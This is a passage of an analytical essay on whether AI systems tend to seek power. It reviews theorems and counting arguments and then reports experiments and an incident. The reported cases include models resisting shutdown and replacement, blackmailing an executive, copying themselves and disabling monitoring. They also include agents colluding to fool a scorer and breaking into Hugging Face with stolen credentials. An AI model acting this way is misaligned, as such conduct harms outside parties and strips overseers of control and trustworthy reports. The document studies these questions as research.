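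Suppose Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternative is the right room, where the agent can settle in either of two spots. If all 100 rewards are independent random numbers, a patient agent goes wherever the reward is highest, so it enters Dreamland 98% of the time. Thorstad concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept the result, engineers can remove the threat by giving machines a Dreamland. If they reply that a clever machine would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

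The second reply is surely the better one, but it makes the result depend on an assumption about which states the agent finds different. If all 98 states in Dreamland have the same reward, Dreamland gets one random number and the two states outside it get one each, so the agent enters Dreamland only 33% of the time instead of 98%. A defender can say that the outside world contains differences that matter to many more goals than the difference between two sheep. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the goals machines are likely to have, which the theorem doesn't prove. The example therefore shows that counting states can't establish the danger on its own, though it gives little reason to expect that a machine with a goal in the outside world would choose to enter Dreamland.

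### Relabelled agents and actual ones

Thorstad's third objection is that facts about relabelled reward functions don't predict what any particular agent will do. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have kept it running. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had one of them.

Thorstad considers whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be an enthusiastic robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts. A crime has the highest value in 18 of them, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

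Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say in a footnote that some relabelled functions may be more likely in practice than others, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats the theorems as results about tendencies across possible goals, not about any fixed agent. Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

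That goes a little too far, because the theorem also indicates how a small mistake could matter. If a designer tries to reward a quiet shutdown but rewards something else slightly too much, the agent may have a reason to keep running. But how often designers make such mistakes, and how often training corrects them, are engineering questions.

### Agents that don't optimise

Turner came to doubt that optimal agents were the right subject. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called maximising objectives an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI. He later said he had made a serious error in dismissing a critic who had raised a similar objection. The critic had argued that optimal behaviour in anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, and is therefore a poor guide to agents that are merely very capable.

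Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They require only that someone can redirect the agent's choices by changing a setting, such as its utility function. Suppose Pac-Man can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four.

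The same tendency appears when a dial numbered from 1 to 6 replaces the utility function and Pac-Man runs into the ghost only when the dial is at 1. Five of the six settings keep him alive, although he isn't maximising anything. An agent that picks at random among good-enough outcomes also shows the tendency. The exception is a "stubborn" agent that chooses the ghost at every setting, because no setting can redirect it.

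If this is right, defenders don't need the money pump argument, since the count can apply even to a machine that does not maximise expected utility. But the result is so general that it is less alarming than it sounds. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to the first move in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five options. If the agent picks the move with the highest reward, at least four times as many relabelled reward functions favour some other move as favour "down". The same is true of each of the other moves, so the count goes against any single option, whether or not it is fatal.

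A bigger difficulty is that changing a real system's reward only partly redirects it. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and a later change of reward may not reverse the tendencies it acquires. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that stronger training methods will be easier to redirect. In a footnote, they mention Turner's argument that a reward function shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. So even if most reward functions would favour power, it doesn't follow that most trained systems would seek it.

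### Counting goals instead of rewards

A common argument about training relies on a similar count, without any theorem:

1. A great many goals would lead a system to behave well during training.
2. Only a few of them are goals that people would want it to have.
3. So the system will probably end up with a goal that people don't want.

Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in a 2023 report on scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a machine a reason to scheme, so there seem to be far more possible schemers than honest machines.

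Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that such arguments depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. These cubes have volumes of 1 cubic centimetre or less. The largest possible volume is 8 cubic centimetres, so if every volume is equally likely, they make up only an eighth of the total.

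We can also list goals in different ways, and the probabilities that indifference assigns will change even though we have learned nothing about training. If we list only two possibilities, that a machine has the goal of helping its users and that it doesn't, indifference gives each a probability of 50%. If we instead list helping users alongside maximising each of a million kinds of object, the probability of a helpful machine falls to about one in a million.

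Belrose and Pope also object that the same counting logic falsely implies that training will nearly always produce a network that fails on new pictures. Suppose a network has learned to sort pictures into ten kinds, and we show it 1,000 new ones. There are 10^1000 ways to label them, and a labelling chosen at random would get about 100 right. Trained networks often get more than 900 right, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

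Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that this comparison should give more weight to the functions that training tends to find, which are simple or produced by many different settings of the network's weights. A count weighted this way correctly predicts that networks will cope with new pictures, and Hubinger thinks it may still favour scheming. Carlsmith argues more loosely that a model could become a schemer in many ways and that, without some account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

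Both replies are fair, but they change the argument. Hubinger needs evidence that harmful goals are simpler, or easier for training to reach, than good ones. Carlsmith gives a reason not to dismiss scheming, but no way to tell whether its probability is 5% or 50%. Belrose and Pope's objection is also limited, because if it is right, counting goals is not evidence of either danger or safety.

The danger also depends on what people can do about a schemer. A reader of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that the last stage of training might turn a harmless model into a schemer without teaching it anything new. Developers could then train an equally capable copy of the harmless model to watch the schemer. The copy would need to check every potentially dangerous action.

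### Where the two disputes meet

Counting goals, reward functions or the states of Dreamland runs into the same problem as Masrani's endless row of balls, because the share of dangerous ones depends on how we arrange them. To predict which goals machines will have, we need to know how likely training is to produce each one, and we can't learn that from mathematics or a list of possible goals.

The missing probability affects published estimates of doom. If someone raised Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems will be hard to build to 90%, on the grounds that most possible goals are bad, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 11.6%. But his 40% is a judgement about engineering and companies, and the share of possible goals that are bad gives little reason to revise it.

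People's starting odds also affect what they conclude from later evidence. Suppose one person counts a million bad goals for every good one, while another thinks good and bad goals equally likely. Both then see a machine pass six independent tests, and a machine with good goals is ten times as likely to pass each test as one with bad goals. By Bayes' rule, both people should multiply their odds in favour of good goals by a million. The first now thinks the machine has an even chance of having good goals, while the second thinks the odds are a million to one in favour. But if a machine with bad goals could recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, the results would not be independent, and both people should change their odds by much less.

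## What tests and incidents show about drives in current systems

Experiments on trained models might show how often training produces machines that seek power. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in situations where they could resist shutdown. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, which nobody had intended.

If drives follow from the pursuit of goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom argue, a model should protect itself or gather resources without prompting whenever this would help with its task. The tendency should also grow with capability, because a more capable model will find more ways that survival or access could be useful. If the behaviour instead comes from training data, instructions or the design of the tests, as their critics argue, it should change when those change, and capability should matter less.

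The predictions overlap because a language model gets much of its goal from its instructions. Changing the wording can change whether survival helps the model achieve that goal, so a result that varies with wording doesn't by itself refute instrumental convergence. Resistance to shutdown would be more revealing if survival served no goal that anyone had given the model.

### Blackmail in an imaginary office

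In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, including its own. According to Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), each model had an ordinary business task and could read a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and most of the 16 models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some scenarios. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this behavior rarer but did not stop it.

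Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, which fits Bostrom's account. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful action was the only way left for a model to preserve its goal, so it may have treated the scenario as a problem to solve. Some models also reasoned about their value to the company rather than any interest of their own. However, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, which counts against the idea that it was just playing along with an obvious fiction.

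In an earlier test, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal strongly and let it find messages about its replacement. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs. In a related test, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of runs, but in less than 1% without the strong instruction. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the attempts to disable monitoring, though not all of them.

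Training can matter just as much. In a May 2026 follow-up study, Anthropic trained Claude on explanations of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Chin reports that more recent Claude models almost never blackmail anyone in the original test. This weakens the prediction that self-preservation must grow with capability. Chin replies that the same motive will reappear in another form, and cites newer problems Anthropic has found, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But a model that helps with fraud may just be too obedient, so these cases don't clearly share a cause with the blackmail.

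Training on text can also teach a model to defend its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that defended its continued operation, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. When tested in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, the model argued for its own survival there too. In one conversation, which an AI judge rated 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, it argued clearly for staying in operation but neither refused a request nor deceived anyone. The experiment does not show that this kind of training is why the models in Anthropic's tests turned to blackmail.

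### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler test in 2025. It asked models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In the first version of the test, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

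The later version of Palisade's shutdown test covered 13 models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to comply. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

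A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem and so accepted the shutdown. Even an attempt to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied |
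|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that it should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown took priority over the maths, and how to accept it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. In a third of the failures in the first row and 89% of those in the second, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which supported the team's explanation. Google DeepMind concluded that the set-up provides little evidence of a wish to survive, though it does not rule out a mild one. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs.

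Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, whereas Google DeepMind's models complied even when they expected deletion. Both findings can be right, because an instruction clear enough to stop all resistance would hide a weaker preference for survival.

In the discussion that followed, one of the Google DeepMind researchers distinguished "narrow" from "general" instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought that the narrow kind, together with a habit of following instructions, explained everything in the experiment. A critic answered that the narrow kind is enough for the original argument, because a model doesn't need a lasting desire to survive if it can work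 out in each session that staying on helps with its current goal.

The critic is right about the argument, since Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only because it couldn't play chess once it was off. But it matters for safety whether a model has only this narrow tendency, because a developer can tell such a model that human control takes priority over its task. The critic doubts that this will work for long, because nobody can list in advance every harmful act that might help with a task. Another reader cited Anthropic's study, in which some models seem to have resisted replacement even without a specific goal, as a case that the narrow tendency can't explain.

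For now, Google DeepMind's result supports Thorstad's point that an agent may find survival useful and still care more about something else, in this case its user's instructions. The result doesn't challenge Bostrom's claim that survival is useful.

### The same choice from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in models' decisions instead of asking models what they want. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. If a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but recommended the new one when it played the replacement, its role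 had changed its judgement of the same facts.

Of 23 models, 13 reversed themselves in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. They cited the costs and risks of switching when cast as the old system but dismissed them when cast as the new one. Random answers would produce this reversal in 25% of scenarios, but they would also produce the opposite reversal equally often, and that almost never happened. The bias persisted in a version where the old system was known to write more malicious or insecure code.

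Across the 23 models, the reversal rate tended to fall slightly as scores on a test of graduate-level science rose (a weak correlation of about −0.2), whereas Omohundro predicted a rise with capability. GPT-5.2 had the best science score and a reversal rate of 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored well and reversed itself in only 3.5% of scenarios. Models that could reason at length before answering usually showed less bias. Switching off this reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small model, raised its reversal rate from 41.6% to 85.6%.

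Wording made a large difference too, as the results for two versions of a larger Qwen model show.

| What the researchers added | Reversals without extended reasoning | Reversals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
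| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The models disagreed with a neutral judge mainly when they faced replacement. When they were cast as the proposed replacement, they mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests they weren't just playing a part by arguing for whichever system they were assigned. A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a further test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

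Migliarini and colleagues conclude that self-preservation is a solvable training problem, not an inevitable result of greater scale. Their figures support the critics' view that a developer's choices matter more than any general law of intelligence. They also warn that a model may hide its bias when it recognises a test. This is a serious concern given the fall from 33.2% to 19.7% when the reasoning model learned that it was being evaluated.

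### What Thorstad thinks the evidence supports

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to doubt that people could switch off a dangerous machine. He examines the claim that it would be difficult to build an agent that pursues its goals competently, but shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe and does not try to prevent such requests.

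He argues that instrumental convergence does not establish this claim. He applies his earlier distinction to the off switch, separating whether pursuing a means is useful, whether it is likely, and whether it is catastrophic. A defender of the claim has to specify all the agent's goals and how much each one counts. The defender must also show that the agent would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals it might have.

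Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat the thing, but its preference can depend on whether he has asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working, yet prefer to stop once somebody tells it to. Google DeepMind's tests suggest that some current models behave this way when the request is clear.

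Thorstad readily accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He doesn't think it follows that they would resist when a catastrophe was at stake, and gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's study:

- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4.
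- Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three models with clearer instructions.

The reason about Grok 4 holds only for runs in which models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The other reasons are good, and Uuk and colleagues reached a similar verdict in their review of a larger body of work. They rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered enough of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not of how likely the danger is. Only two of the studies dealt with self-preservation, and both used artificial crises. None of the 19 scored highly on whether its results would carry over to ordinary use.

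The review covers models released up to the middle of 2025. According to the review, its findings do not refute the theory, since drives might appear only at higher levels of capability. It was published in October 2026, after an incident outside the laboratory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they did not. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

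About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to private records and shared what they found. Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

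The trouble started when agents looked for other ways to pass tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they believed that the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and they could have passed by handing in the data they already had.

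METR used AI systems to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 were classified as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking a solution or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. An agent could have several motives, but for about 60 the main one was to understand the scorer. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and warns that the AI systems made mistakes.

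### A narrow goal and general means

The agents pursued convergent means to a narrow goal, which was to pass a test. Without instructions from any person, they acquired information, credentials and computing resources that belonged to other people, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. They treated these things as means. One agent that had coordinated much of the work seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once others found no link between the company and their tasks. This is convergence of the narrow kind. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", while a commenter suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and these descriptions can both be true.

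Ambiguous instructions may account for the shutdown tests, but they don't explain the attack. The agents knew that only the intended flaw counted, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The test's design did contribute, because it combined impossible tasks, training in hacking and thousands of agents running at once, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. But the agents attacked a real outside company, and nobody had designed the test to tempt them into doing so.

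Self-preservation explains very little of what happened. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and some ended their own runs to get information for the rest. An agent that thought it had already failed had little to lose by doing this. Others wrote that their help would bring them no benefit and called it altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help in this way. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models, and whose researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from the incident how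 much of it came from training.

The July incident shows that harmful pursuit of useful means is not just hypothetical. Thorstad's recorded cases of misdirected AI were harmless, and he doubted that a system with a good understanding of morality would have a crude goal. The July agents understood that they were doing wrong but pursued a test score anyway. Their conduct also weakens Müller and Cannon's suggestion that a machine able to think beyond its task would come to see that some things matter more than winning. One agent refused to join the attack for ethical reasons, and another vetoed a plan to use login details from a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

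The incident doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the people they attacked shut them out within days. The incident also doesn't affect Gallow's results about random desires, because these agents' goals were not random. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

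The attack is more worrying for anyone who hopes that many machines of similar ability will keep one another in check. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Agents with the same training can make the same bad decision together. Carlsmith had named cooperation between machines as a gap in the classic argument.

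Carlsmith had also expected testing to reveal many problems before companies deployed a system. Such testing gives little protection against agents like these, which attacked Hugging Face during a test. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI told METR it had not intended for production.
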